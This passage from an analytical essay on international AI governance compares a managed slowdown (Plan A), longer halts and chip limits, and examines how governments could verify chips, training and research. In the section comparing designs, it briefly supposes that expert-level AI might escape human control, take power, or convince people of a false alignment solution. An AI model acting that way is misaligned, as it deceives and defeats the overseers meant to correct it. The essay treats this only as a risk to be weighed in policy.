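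Another option is to restrict the supply of chips and let algorithms advance slowly. A contributor to the same discussion called this "Plan A*" and thought it could often gain 15 to 30 years by itself. Davidson favours a similar plan, in which he would ban the building of new AI chips and chip factories and then raise capabilities gradually through better software.

### Why not wait longer?

Alexander thinks the biggest danger of going slowly is that the agreement will collapse before anyone has made good use of it. The START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for about three decades, but Russia suspended its participation in 2023 and the last treaty expired in 2026. The nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years.

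Friedman reports that the authors put the chance of Plan A's agreement collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years at about 48%. If the risk were constant, it would be 6.3% a year, and the agreement would have a 27% chance of surviving twenty years and a 14% chance of surviving thirty. A constant rate may be too pessimistic about later years, because governments get used to agreements that work. But the calculation shows why the authors don't want to rely on a treaty for half a century.

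A long wait also gives a secret project more time. Alexander reports an estimate that such a project would need somewhat over a decade before it could become decisive. Chips and algorithms also keep improving during the wait, and once a university's computers can train a dangerous system, neither government can be confident that the other isn't hiding one. Alexander thinks stopping all progress in chips and algorithms could require authoritarian measures or a general economic slowdown.

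Delaying superintelligence also prolongs exposure to other dangers, including nuclear war and engineered pandemics, which safe and capable AI might help to prevent. Suppose that superintelligence built today had a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe, that every five years of safety work halved this chance, and that other disasters added a risk of 0.2% a year. Each additional year of delay would then reduce the total risk for the first 24 years and increase it after that. If safety work took ten years to halve the risk, the best delay would be 38 years. These numbers are invented, but they fit Alexander's view that this consideration alone would justify a delay of decades, not centuries.

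A complete halt would also delay the benefits of more advanced AI. Alexander regards preventing technological progress as historically one of the worst bets a society can make, and Plan A is partly an attempt to avoid losing those benefits. In the story, human-level AI cures diseases and makes the economy grow so fast that the US government pays every citizen $25,000 in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for falling prices. Under a complete halt, people would still have today's AI but would have to wait for most of this.

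### Why MIRI would wait anyway

In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that MIRI's Nate Soares calls Plan A the best concrete vision of a positive future he has seen, but doubts it would work as written. Soares expects people who use AI to work on alignment to "converge on wrong answers". He thinks that probably nobody can safely reach superintelligence with anything like modern methods, and that people are unlikely to listen to this answer. Bowkis and colleagues have a similar worry about automated alignment research. Soares still sees some value in attempting Plan A, because it might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to switch to Plan S.

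A long halt is more attractive if the world would be better prepared by the end. One reader in the online discussion wanted to use the time to make people more intelligent, for example by genetically engineering embryos, so that a wiser generation could decide what to do about AI. One of the plan's authors replied that substantially raising the whole population's intelligence would take at least forty years, and that cleverer people might build superintelligence faster. At a failure rate of 6.3% a year, an agreement would have only a 7% chance of lasting that long.

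Others in the discussion expected politics to improve. France and Germany are on far better terms than they were in 1926, and relations between the United States and China might improve as much over a century. If so, a new agreement could follow one that broke down. The case for a long halt therefore doesn't depend on a single treaty lasting, as long as the world has enough time to negotiate a replacement before anyone builds superintelligence.

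### What if the agreement fails after ten years?

Plan A's critics worry most about the hardware that would build up under it. Davidson compares the new data centres to dry tinder that a city piles up while it holds a fire outside the gates. He calculates from Plan A's figures that the world's computing power would grow about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033, and another 100-fold by 2040. Plan A estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI automates and accelerates AI research, about five times as fast.

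Suppose that an agreement begins in 2030 and fails in 2040. With the chips of 2030, the last step from automated AI research to superintelligence would have taken one year. After *n* tenfold increases in computing power, it takes

1 year / 5ⁿ.

The table applies this rule to each design. Only the 10,000-fold increase comes from Davidson; the other chip numbers are assumptions.

| Design | Computing power in 2040, compared with 2030 | Length of the last step |
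|---|---|---|
| Plan A, data centres survive | 10,000 times | 14 hours |
| Plan A, rivals destroy the new data centres | The same | 1 year |
| Plan S, chip production continues | 10 times | 10 weeks |
| MIRI's halt, fixed stock of chips | The same | 1 year |
| Chip limits, slow software progress | The same | 1 year |

The plans would also leave developers at different starting points. After MIRI's halt or Plan S, developers might first have to build AI that can automate research, which would give governments more warning. Under Plan A, AI systems would have had that ability for years, and a cheater could immediately use algorithms that companies had published but regulators had banned. Under chip limits, the gap would depend on how far software had advanced. But unlike the halt, Plan A would have produced years of alignment research by expert-level AI.

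The 14-hour figure is almost certainly too low. A reader of *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* objected that some experiments take a fixed time however many chips a company owns. If such experiments filled just 10% of the original year, the last step would still take about 37 days, which is very little time for a government to understand what is happening and respond.

A faster intelligence explosion isn't necessarily more dangerous. The review *Plan A by AI 2040* argues that the risk may depend more on how well people understand alignment when the explosion happens. Davidson's argument also depends on how dangerous AI would be without a deal. If an explosion was 99% likely to kill everyone anyway, making it faster could add little danger. But if a lack of chips would have prevented an explosion and the risk of extinction was only 10%, the extra hardware could do great harm.

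### Would anyone destroy the data centres?

The paper proposes "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction" to deal with the stored-up hardware. China would build its new data centres in Canada and the United States would build its own in Mongolia, within easy reach of the other side. Each country's chips would also need regular coded messages from the other country to keep working. If either side broke the agreement, both would lose their new data centres.

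Davidson's main objection is that a government might not go through with destroying a cheating rival's data centres, because it would expect to lose its own. Nuclear deterrence works by making each side afraid to attack, and here that fear would protect the cheater. To prevent quick rebuilding, the government would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy.

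China would have a further reason to hesitate. In Plan A, it would have more than half as much computing power as the United States in 2040, but only a tenth as much in the chips that each side keeps in secure storage. Destroying the data centres would therefore worsen its position in any race that followed. Davidson suggests that reliable AI systems could be programmed to bomb the data centres without human approval. That would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could wreck both economies before anyone checked it.

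False alarms are likely to be a problem in any case. In *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, the blogger 1a3orn points out that radar can detect a missile launch, whereas governments would learn of an AI takeoff from experts who disagree with each other. A government might also trigger the destruction for other reasons, such as having an economy that depends less on AI than its rival's.

According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, Larsen accepts that building the data centres makes sense only if covert projects are a serious concern and both verification and the threat of destruction are reliable. These are demanding conditions. If the threat is unreliable, restricting chips looks better, and the AI Futures Project has no decisive argument against it. Its main worry is that a secret project with, say, 100,000 chips could become decisive if everyone else lacked the vast data centres that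 would otherwise dwarf it.

Restricting chips also has drawbacks. Better software leaks to secret projects more easily than hardware does, and more efficient models may be harder to understand. Davidson nevertheless leans towards restricting chips first because that is easier to reverse. A government can build more data centres later if it finds software progress too dangerous, but reversing a data centre build-up would mean destroying something extremely valuable.

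The most drastic version, which Scher and colleagues considered but did not adopt, would dismantle the supply chain for AI chips, including the machines that print the most advanced ones. A contributor to the project's discussion who favoured this guessed that rebuilding would take 10 to 20 years. China's experience gives that estimate some support. According to a Reuters report quoted in the discussion, former ASML engineers in China completed a prototype printing machine in 2025, but it had not yet made a working chip, and the government was aiming for one by 2028. One of the plan's authors called dismantling "plausibly as good or better than Plan A".

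A related criticism of Plan S in the same discussion is that if chip factories keep expanding and improving throughout a shutdown, the world stores up hardware even though nobody is training new models. A long halt needs limits on chip production to avoid the problem that its supporters see in Plan A.

### Who rejects the whole idea?

Many critics reject the forecast as well as the plan. The journalist Timothy B. Lee found *AI 2040* so implausible that he didn't know where to begin. Mowshowitz thinks Lee is wrong about AI but agrees that anyone who doesn't expect superintelligence soon should oppose the plan, because its drawbacks would be real. This objection applies even more strongly to a long halt, which would give a sceptic fewer benefits.

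Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, is unsure which forecast is right. He suggests that both camps agree in advance on signs that would justify a slowdown, such as unemployment above 25%. Mowshowitz likes the idea in theory but doubts that anyone would keep to the agreement, since developers have already crossed several supposed red lines.

The writer Maxwell Tabarrok asks what a pause in 2023 could have taught anyone about making Anthropic's Mythos safe. He thinks companies have made considerable progress on alignment while improving their products, partly because customers want AI that does as they ask. Larsen replied that Plan A is not an indefinite pause, since it lets AI advance quickly to the level of top experts. That is a good defense of Plan A, but it doesn't apply to MIRI's halt. Supporters of that halt have to show that research on weaker systems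 will still be useful for much stronger ones.

Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, objects to planning on this scale. He prefers the trial and error that societies have always used, fears what governments would do with the powers they gained, and doubts that the American economy would grow by 50% in 2032, as it does in the story. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* says he has misread the plan, which would allow ten years of trial and error instead of a few months and spread access to advanced AI among more companies and countries. It also defends the growth forecasts.

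Mowshowitz finds those forecasts too optimistic but says that slower growth would not change the main recommendations. He is probably right as far as safety goes, but the growth matters a good deal politically, because the promise of rapid gains is supposed to help make a long slowdown acceptable to voters and companies.

1a3orn criticises the lack of a procedure for settling disputes. In one episode of the story, a Chinese company finds a way for AI to keep learning after its release. Chinese regulators think this is fine, but American regulators want to ban it. The two presidents bargain, threaten and shout at each other until Xi Jinping agrees to a ban. 1a3orn doubts that governments would make their economies so vulnerable to each other without first agreeing on rules for disputes. One of the authors replied that they had debated how much structure to include and would accept a better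 proposal, but that even this arrangement improves on the present one. That may be true for the world as a whole, but before signing, each government would still want to know how it could lose a dispute.

Privacy is another difficulty. By 1a3orn's account, *AI 2040* guarantees that AI companies will delete customers' queries only on computing power equal to 100,000 H100s, out of about 100 billion. Governments could inspect most of the rest, at a time when nearly all work would pass through AI. The plan's author replied that it could work with a much larger private share, and that only Plan S has a serious claim to be less threatening to privacy. A halt has an advantage on privacy, at least while ordinary life depends less on AI.

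Some readers doubt that development would stop at the ceiling. Millions of expert-level systems might find a route to superintelligence long before 2040, or take power without reaching it. An author replied that governments would have to pause at a lower level if the safeguards could not cope with systems as capable as top experts, and to pause for longer if alignment took longer. Plan A would then become more like Plan S and lose part of its advantage, because weaker systems would help less with alignment.

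The authors have also conceded several smaller points. A participant in the online discussion reported that Romeo Dean, one of the authors, accepted that publishing algorithms might attract researchers instead of discouraging them, so slowing algorithmic progress would depend mostly on regulators. The authors wish they had separated their predictions from their recommendations more clearly, and they are unhappy with their proposal for a heavy tax on AI persuasion. They also promised to credit *Superintelligence Strategy* for the related idea of deterrence by sabotage.

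### Which beliefs favour which design?

*AI 2040* favors Plan S if the agreement is stable and more capable AI would help little with safety or be too dangerous to build. It favors Plan A if the agreement is unstable and more capable AI would be helpful and safe.

A small calculation shows how far these beliefs can compensate for each other. Suppose that alignment would take 25 years under a halt, and that expert-level AI would make the work five times as fast. Plan A's agreement then has to last only 5 years. But expert-level AI might also ruin the project, by escaping human control or by convincing people of a false solution. Plan A gives the better chance of success as long as the chance of this is below

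1 − (1 − f)ᵀ,

where *f* is the yearly chance that the agreement fails and *T* is the number of years saved, which is 20 in this case.

| Yearly chance that the agreement fails | Acceptable risk if AI makes the work 5 times as fast | Acceptable risk if AI makes it twice as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 6.3% | 73% | 56% |
| 1% | 18% | 12% |

If agreements last as long as the authors estimate, Plan A is better than a halt even if expert-level AI is quite likely to ruin the project. If the agreement is very stable, a one-in-five risk of ruin is enough to make a halt better. The disagreement with MIRI can therefore persist between people who agree about alignment but disagree about how long treaties last. Someone as pessimistic as Soares about AI's help with alignment might prefer a halt on either estimate.

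The calculation favours Plan A too much because it treats every collapse as equally bad. A failed Plan A could leave far more hardware behind than a failed halt with limits on chips, so the acceptable risks should be lower than those in the table unless governments would really destroy their data centres.

| Belief about alignment | Agreement likely to last about a decade | Agreement likely to last several decades |
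|---|---|---|
| Expert-level AI can help solve it safely | Plan A, if the threat to destroy data centres is believable; otherwise chip limits with slow software progress | Plan A or a shorter version of Plan S |
| It needs decades of human work | A halt that also dismantles much of the chip supply | MIRI's halt |

Every design does worst if alignment is hard and the agreement is short-lived. A halt would end before the alignment research was finished, and Plan A would depend on AI that could not be trusted to do that research. If the chip supply had been dismantled, there would at least be years to negotiate another agreement after the first one broke down.

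## Could each side check that the other had stopped?

Any agreement to stop or slow AI depends on governments being able to catch each other cheating. They would have to find existing AI chips, track new ones, check what the known chips are doing, and make sure that banned research has stopped.

Chips get most of the attention because they are the easiest ingredient of AI to inspect. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by its scientific advisers, points out that anyone can copy data and algorithms, whereas large-scale computing needs big data centres that outsiders can find, measure and restrict.

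Two long studies survey the verification methods. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, assume that the cheater is a government with ample resources and that leaders on both sides badly want the agreement to work. They conclude that most of the methods need years of development, but that governments could probably verify many agreements even at short notice if they let each other's inspectors in.

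In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack, Trager and colleagues deliberately assume difficult conditions: developers can train AI across many scattered data centres with little loss of efficiency, algorithms improve quickly, armies and spy agencies use AI for secret work, and a treaty may have to cover even those uses. On these assumptions, nobody can yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but governments could do so after five years of serious effort. Detailed rules for AI in weapons would still be hard to verify then.

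| Task | What inspectors would examine | Possible today? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find existing chips | Data centres, power use, sales records | Yes, for large sites | Small or deliberately hidden sites |
| Track new chips | Factories and shipments | Yes, with access to every factory | Smuggling and old stockpiles |
| Check what known chips are doing | Network traffic, repeated samples of the work | Only crudely | Unfinished equipment, leaks of secrets |
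| Check that research has stopped | Researchers, and the methods used in permitted training | Partly | Few physical traces |

### Finding the chips that already exist

MIRI's draft makes each government responsible for finding the chips on its territory while foreign inspectors watch. Owners would have to report every cluster above the 16-chip limit. The authorities could compare those reports with sales records, question the technicians who build data centres, and send in the police if they suspected smuggling. Each government would then register the location, type and quantity of the chips, with serial numbers where they exist, and update the register every 90 days.

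Scher and colleagues think the difficulty of finding a data centre depends on its size. Those with 100,000 chips are easy to find because of their buildings and power use, and intelligence agencies can probably find those with 10,000. It is unclear whether they could find those with 1,000, and finding clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. Finding the large sites could take days or weeks. Moving small clusters into monitored buildings would take longer, partly because somebody might have to build the space first.

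In future, chips could report their location. A chip that responds to a nearby server within a tiny fraction of a second cannot be on another continent. But the chip has to sign its responses with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. Scher and Thiergart would therefore begin with inspectors who count chips and install cameras.

According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project estimates that the United States and China could locate 98.5% of existing chips by finding the giant data centres and then following the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC.

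The project's own analysis, quoted in the discussion of *Additional Research for Plan A*, gives the estimate as a range. If China begins diverting chips a year before the deal and both governments act competently, China could hide between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power (an 80% range) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The median is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 0.75% of the about 200 million that exist in the scenario at the start of 2029. The 98.5% is therefore close to a bad case rather than the central estimate.

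These figures are judgements. The project says that its team members had different intuitions about covert projects and that it remains substantially uncertain. The assumption of one year's preparation probably matters most, because a government that saw a treaty coming could start preparing several years earlier, before any monitoring began.

Smuggling shows how large the gaps in present knowledge are. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about 3% of the world's stock, while the United States was trying to stop them. China might declare all of these chips under a treaty, but a declaration that left out several hundred thousand would still look plausible to an outsider, because Epoch AI's 90% range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. American intelligence agencies presumably know more than Epoch AI does, but they would need to know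 a lot more to be sure of finding 98.5%.

### What could the missing 1.5% do?

If 660,000 H100-equivalents were 3% of the world's stock at the end of 2025, the whole stock was about 22 million. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected that it would grow 2.25-fold a year. At that rate, the world would have about 46 million in December 2026. 1.5% of that is 690,000, slightly more than Elon Musk's company xAI had at the end of 2025.

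A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP is a reasonable benchmark for a recent frontier model. Epoch AI projected that between 10 and 80 notable models would exceed that amount of training compute by 2027. The table again assumes that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second.

| Hidden share of the world's stock | H100-equivalents | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 46,000 | 9 weeks | 21 months |
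| 0.75% | 345,000 | 8 days | 12 weeks |
| 1.5% | 690,000 | 4 days | 6 weeks |

Even the smallest share of chips in the project's range could train a frontier-sized model in about two months, and 1.5% of the chips would pass MIRI's 10²⁴ FLOP limit in an hour. Finding 98.5% of the chips is therefore not enough to enforce a ban on large training runs.

The times assume that the chips work together efficiently, which is hard to achieve while hiding them. An H100 uses about 700 watts, so 690,000 would need nearly half a gigawatt before cooling, roughly half the output of a large nuclear reactor. Newer chips need less power for the same work, but a single site of that size would still be very conspicuous. The cheater could spread the chips over 700 sites of 1,000 each, but training would be slower and each site would add to the risk of getting caught. If inspectors had a 0.1% chance of finding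 each site in a year, they would have a 50% chance of finding at least one. At 1% per site, they would almost certainly find one.

Finding one site doesn't reveal the whole project, though. A thousand undeclared chips might belong to a smuggler or a careless university.

### Why would a secret project need a decade?

The AI Futures Project thinks a covert project with the missing 1.5% of chips would need over a decade to become decisive. Those chips could train a frontier model in days, but reaching superintelligence takes many experiments as well as one large training run, and the covert project would have to do them with far fewer chips than a leading company. One of the plan's defenders, replying under Zvi Mowshowitz's review, puts the disadvantage at about 30-fold.

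The project derives its estimate from a detailed model, but a rough sum gives a similar answer. By Plan A's rule of five times the speed for ten times the compute, a 30-fold disadvantage would make an intelligence explosion

5^(log₁₀ 30) ≈ 11

times as slow. If the last step to superintelligence would have taken a leading company one year, the secret project would need 11.

| Compute disadvantage | If a leading company needs 6 months | If it needs 1 year | If it needs 2 years |
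|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 2.5 years | 5 years | 10 years |
| 15-fold | 3.3 years | 6.6 years | 13 years |
| 30-fold | 5.4 years | 11 years | 22 years |
| 100-fold | 12.5 years | 25 years | 50 years |

The 30-fold figure probably corresponds to the median hidden share of 0.75%. A cheater with 1.5% would have twice as many chips, so the 15-fold row would apply, and by this calculation the cheater would need less than seven years. But a project that started with today's AI would take longer, because it would first have to automate AI research.

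Better algorithms could shorten the time much more than a few extra chips would. If they made the hidden chips ten times as productive, the 11 years would shrink to about two. Varying the hidden share across its whole range, from 0.1% to 1.4%, changes the time by a factor of six. Algorithms have recently improved between threefold and tenfold a year, so a few years of unrestricted research would have a larger effect than that.

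A faster project also gives inspectors less time to find it. If they had a 10% chance of finding it each year, they would have a 69% chance over 11 years but only 19% over two. Allowing for detection, the plan's defender gives a covert project about a 10% chance of reaching the level of top human experts before 2040. The estimated chance that the agreement itself fails is much higher, at roughly 50%, so an open collapse is the greater danger.

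A participant in the discussion of *Additional Research for Plan A* suggested that someone might find a design that learns as efficiently as a brain, which might need far less compute than the model allows. The project's supporters reply that such leaps are rare and that people have long tried to copy the brain without success. The track record supports them, but the estimate still depends on nobody discovering such a design.

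### Keeping track of new chips

New chips are easier to track than old ones because only a handful of companies can make them. Under MIRI's draft, inspectors would monitor each stage of production, from the memory and processors to testing and packaging, and track the finished chips to a registered data centre. Any factory that refused would have to stop making AI chips. Owners would have to give 14 days' notice before moving chips, and a broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors certified its destruction.

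All of this can be done with existing technology, but it requires American inspectors in the factories of the Chinese chipmaker SMIC and Chinese inspectors wherever Intel and TSMC make AI chips.

American export controls are the closest thing to a trial, and the results are poor. According to *The H20 Problem*, a paper from the Washington think tank Institute for Progress, the Chinese company Huawei used shell companies to buy over two million advanced chip dies, the pieces of silicon at the heart of chips. Huawei also stockpiled a year's supply of specialised memory after plans to restrict its sale leaked almost six months early. A treaty would take much longer than that to negotiate, and the talks would be public, so companies would have more time to stockpile.

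Investigators can trace some of the trade afterwards. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth $13.4 million in total, that reached Hong Kong and mainland China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. The 660,000 H100s in Epoch AI's estimate would cost around $20 billion at 2025 prices, so those shipments make up less than a thousandth of the estimated trade. An organisation without police powers can't be expected to find most of it, but the difference shows how little one careful search can reveal.

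A treaty should work better than export controls. Beijing has had every reason to welcome smuggled chips, but under a treaty it would have promised to stop the smuggling, and inspectors would count chips at the factory instead of looking for them years later. A government could still divert chips from factories on its own territory, but factory staff would have to falsify records in front of foreign inspectors, which seems much riskier than buying chips through a shell company.

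### What are the known chips doing?

If a ban on training allowed existing models to stay in use, inspectors would need to distinguish training from inference (running a finished model), because the same chips can do both.

One difference between training a model and running it is how much the chips communicate. During training, groups of chips constantly send each other corrections to the model's weights, but when they answer users' questions, they mostly send text. Inspectors could therefore cut the fast connections between groups and leave slow ones for text. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links inside the group and very slow links to the outside. They consider the method especially promising because it needs only minor changes to existing equipment and wouldn't require inspectors to see anyone's code.

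For a model with a trillion weights, one full set of corrections is about a trillion bytes. At 10 million bytes per second, sending it would take

10¹² / 10⁷ = 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours.

Without the limit it would take around a second. But developers have found ways to train with far less communication. A rough calculation based on a 72-billion-weight model trained this way suggests the limit might slow training only tenfold. Nobody has published a test on a frontier-sized model with thousands of groups, so the real figure could be very different.

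Inspectors could also record what enters and leaves a group of chips, pick random samples, and run the declared model again to see whether it gives the same output. If they repeat a fraction *f* of the work and the owner has slipped in *n* forbidden computations, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

Repeating one computation in a thousand gives a 63% chance of catching a cheater who has run 1,000 forbidden computations, and a 99% chance if the cheater has run 5,000. These odds hold only if honest computers get exactly the same result when they repeat a computation, which AI chips normally don't. The Chinese company DeepSeek and the American company Thinking Machines have solved this problem for their own training runs. Thinking Machines reports a slowdown of about 5%.

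Another idea is to erase the chips' memory regularly, so that a secret training run would keep losing its progress. This method is further from ready. In an early test, the engineering firm Amodo Design took about 24 hours to provably erase one rack of equipment, and left over 100 trillion bytes of storage unerased. Moving the storage drives out of the rack might cut the time to under an hour.

A cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof could let a company show mathematically that it had run an approved model while keeping the model and its users' questions secret. In a small experiment in 2026, producing the proof took over a million times as long as the computation. Inspectors would need to request proofs for only a sample, perhaps one computation in a billion, which would reduce the overhead to about 0.1%. But long conversations could make each proof require thousands of times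 more computing, and programming errors in such systems have let people prove false statements.

Measuring power use from outside the building would be far simpler but easy to fool. One experimenter had an AI system train a small model so that the training run's power use over time traced the outline of a reclining man. A government could presumably make training look like ordinary customer traffic.

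None of these checks has to be perfect, because inspectors can combine them. Researchers have proposed six largely independent layers: security features built into chips, two kinds of monitoring device attached to them, and three methods that rely on people, including whistleblowing. If each layer missed half of all violations and the layers were fully independent, one violation in 64 would escape all six. A government that controls both the building and the staff could defeat several layers at once, so the real protection would be weaker.

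### When would the equipment be ready?

Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that the monitoring equipment for Plan A would take one to two years to prepare. He had recently recommended grants to organisations developing this equipment, so he knows the field but also has a stake in it. His estimate is plausible for simple devices such as network recorders, which need no new chip designs. The test results above suggest that the full set of equipment would take longer.

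Security features inside the chips would take longest. Scher and colleagues rely on a 2024 estimate that it would take two to five years to develop features that could withstand a government trying to avoid getting caught. They kept that estimate because they saw no significant progress in the following year. Adding the features to chips already in use might take another one to two years, for a total of three to seven. Less secure versions could be available within months.

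IFP recommends that the US government's AI testing centre and the industry set up a joint consortium to build prototypes, hardware testbeds and a data centre in which outsiders could verify everything. It also wants intelligence agencies to develop their own ways of monitoring computing power. These proposals are sensible, but much still has to be built. If the AI Futures Project is right about 2027, automated AI researchers will arrive before most of this equipment is ready.

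A halt is easier to verify than a slowdown. A data centre that is switched off uses almost no power, so inspectors can confirm a shutdown, which MIRI's draft requires in doubtful cases, without any of this technology. Governments could therefore verify a strict halt years before they could verify Plan A. Until the equipment was ready, inspectors could live on site and approve some uses, but companies would lose much of their AI business. The promise that existing systems can stay in use depends more on this technology than the halt itself does.

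### Has the research stopped?

A ban on research is harder to verify than a limit on chips. Inspectors can check chips' serial numbers and electricity use, but an important idea is harder to detect because it can fit in an email. Finding no banned research also doesn't prove that a country is complying, since it may be hiding its work well.

Scher and colleagues rely mainly on the small number of people who could do the research, which they estimate at thousands or tens of thousands. Governments would interview researchers, protect and reward whistleblowers, and gather intelligence on the rest. Inspectors can also see which methods a company uses when it trains a permitted medium-sized model, and an unfamiliar method suggests that somebody has been doing forbidden research.

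If, hypothetically, each person working on a secret project had a 1% chance of exposing it each year, the project's overall chance of exposure would depend heavily on how many people were involved.

| People on the project | Chance of exposure in one year | Chance of exposure in three years |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18% | 45% |
| 50 | 39% | 78% |
| 200 | 87% | 99.8% |

Random interviews would help less. If inspectors interviewed 5% of researchers each year, they would have a 92% chance of meeting at least one of 50 conspirators. But if only one conspirator in ten revealed anything in an interview, the chance of discovery would fall to 22%.

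A dictatorship can reduce the chance of exposure to well below 1% by watching its scientists and threatening their families. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly built a germ-weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments learned its scale only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Scher and Thiergart say that interviews and whistleblower programmes are likely to be effective and have strong precedent, but the Soviet case suggests they may take far too long.

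Intelligence agencies can also notice when scientists stop publishing. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov saw that American and British journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and concluded that their governments were working on a bomb. A research ban would make this clue useless, because researchers who obeyed it would stop publishing too. Inspectors would instead have to check where the researchers now work.

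Automation also makes secret research harder to detect. In the Anthropic experiment described earlier, nine copies of Claude did research that two people had started. If a secret project needs ten people instead of 200, far fewer people could leak it. But the copies need chips to run on, and a covert project that used legal AI systems would risk discovery by the inspectors who monitor their use. So as AI takes over research, verifying a research ban increasingly depends on monitoring chips.

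One participant in the discussion of *AI 2040* wanted much tighter control, with Chinese officials constantly present in American AI laboratories, American officials in Chinese ones, and security clearances for researchers. This would make secret work in known laboratories very difficult. But another participant pointed out that if somebody then discovered a way to build superintelligence with very few chips, both governments would know about it, and each could use it secretly despite chip inspections. The agreement would then depend on both governments being too frightened to use the discovery, which is much more to expect of them than signing a treaty they can check.

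### How well do older inspections carry over?

Governments have inspected each other's most dangerous technology for decades. In the first few years of the START I treaty, American and Soviet (later Russian) inspectors visited missile sites hundreds of times. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors over 700 declared nuclear facilities. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention declared 97 production sites, and inspectors have confirmed the destruction of most.

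These cases show that rivals will accept foreign inspectors at sensitive sites. Chips are fairly comparable to missiles, since both are expensive, both come from few factories, and inspectors can count them. START I also included a secret exchange of the coordinates of strategic weapons, much like MIRI's register of chips.

The history also suggests that better verification can make new treaties possible. Harack and colleagues note that new ways of checking missiles near the end of the Cold War helped to produce the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range weapons. When checks were too weak, negotiators settled for narrower agreements, such as the 1963 test ban, which left out underground nuclear tests because they were hard to detect. An AI agreement could likewise begin with large data centres, though Scher and colleagues warn that a gradual start would leave time to hide the smaller ones.

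Once inspectors get inside, AI training is harder to check than nuclear weapons work. A missile has one purpose, but the same data centre can answer customers' questions in the morning and train a forbidden model at night. Nuclear work often leaves traces of uranium that inspectors can collect with a cloth. Training leaves no similar traces, and it produces a file that someone can copy and carry away. Producing material for a bomb usually takes months or years, but 690,000 chips could finish a frontier-sized training run between two weekly inspections.

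Chemical weapons inspections are a closer comparison, because many ordinary factories use ingredients that could also go into weapons. They also show the limits of relying on declarations. Syria declared its chemical weapons in 2013, and inspectors kept finding gaps in its declaration for years.

Research bans have the weakest precedents for verification. The Biological Weapons Convention, which restricts work that a small team can do in an ordinary-looking laboratory, has no routine inspections.

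### What would a rival learn?

Inspectors with enough access to catch cheating may also be able to steal secrets. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff, and regard it as the central political challenge for some agreements. A Chinese inspector in an American data centre might learn how a company trains its models or what its customers ask. American inspectors in China would want to visit some of the places Beijing most wants to keep closed. In the contracts C4ADS examined, most of the Chinese institutions buying restricted chips had ties to the government and the defence industry. Friedman says a shared fear of AI leaves several questions unresolved, including who would inspect military-linked sites.

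The proposed solution is to have machines check the secret work and report to inspectors only whether it follows the rules. Harack and colleagues would put simple monitoring devices in ordinary data centres and build one special data centre that both sides had checked down to the hardware. This centre would re-examine samples of the work without revealing them. Building a computer that both the American and Chinese governments trust, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order", may be the hardest engineering task in the plan.

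If that proves impossible, the inspecting side could bring its own computer and the host could isolate it to limit what leaks out. By one estimate, engineers could hold leaks to about 1,000 bits per second for less than 1% of the data centre's cost. Stealing a trillion-weight model at that speed would take 250 years, so isolation would protect the models very well. It would hardly protect the ideas behind them, because a ten-page description of a new training method could leak in about four minutes.

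This drawback is greater for the country that is ahead, currently the United States. It would be smaller under a halt than under a slowdown, because nobody could lawfully use stolen methods to train a larger model. But those methods would immediately become valuable again if the agreement collapsed.

### Would anyone act on the evidence?

The evidence inspectors find will usually be indirect, such as a missing shipment of chips, an unexplained rise in power use or a researcher whose new job makes no sense. Each of these has innocent explanations, and leaders who have staked their reputations on a treaty will want to believe them. In some of *AI 2040*'s own failure scenarios, the monitoring works but regulators defer to the companies or approve weak safety arguments.

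This happened after anthrax killed at least 60 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk in 1979. American intelligence suspected a leak from a weapons facility, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found that plausible. In 1992, Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military had been responsible.

A calculation shows why explaining evidence away can seem reasonable. Suppose that a government thinks there is a 5% chance that its rival is cheating, and then finds an anomaly that is ten times as likely if the rival is cheating as if it isn't. The chance rises to

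(0.05 × 10) / (0.05 × 10 + 0.95) ≈ 34%.

After one anomaly, an innocent explanation is still more likely than a violation, and officials can honestly say so. A second, independent anomaly of the same strength raises the chance of a violation to 84%. But officials who judge each anomaly separately, starting again from 5%, will dismiss them all.

Better sensors aren't enough unless governments also have the decision procedure that 1a3orn's review of *AI 2040* found missing. Wagman (2026), a former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, suggests one in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*. Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible and wants cheating to be detectable and its consequences serious enough that complying is the rational choice. The two governments would agree in advance on warning signs, such as an unusual rise in chip use or a rapid increase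 in AI research done by AI alone. When a sign appeared, specified work would slow or stop before anyone had proved a violation.

The same approach could apply to inspections. Two unexplained anomalies within a year could automatically trigger a visit, so officials would not have to accuse a nuclear power of cheating to inspect a building. Some visits would turn out to be unnecessary, but they would do far less harm than a mistaken accusation. Under MIRI's draft, by contrast, the United States or China could veto a visit to its own territory.

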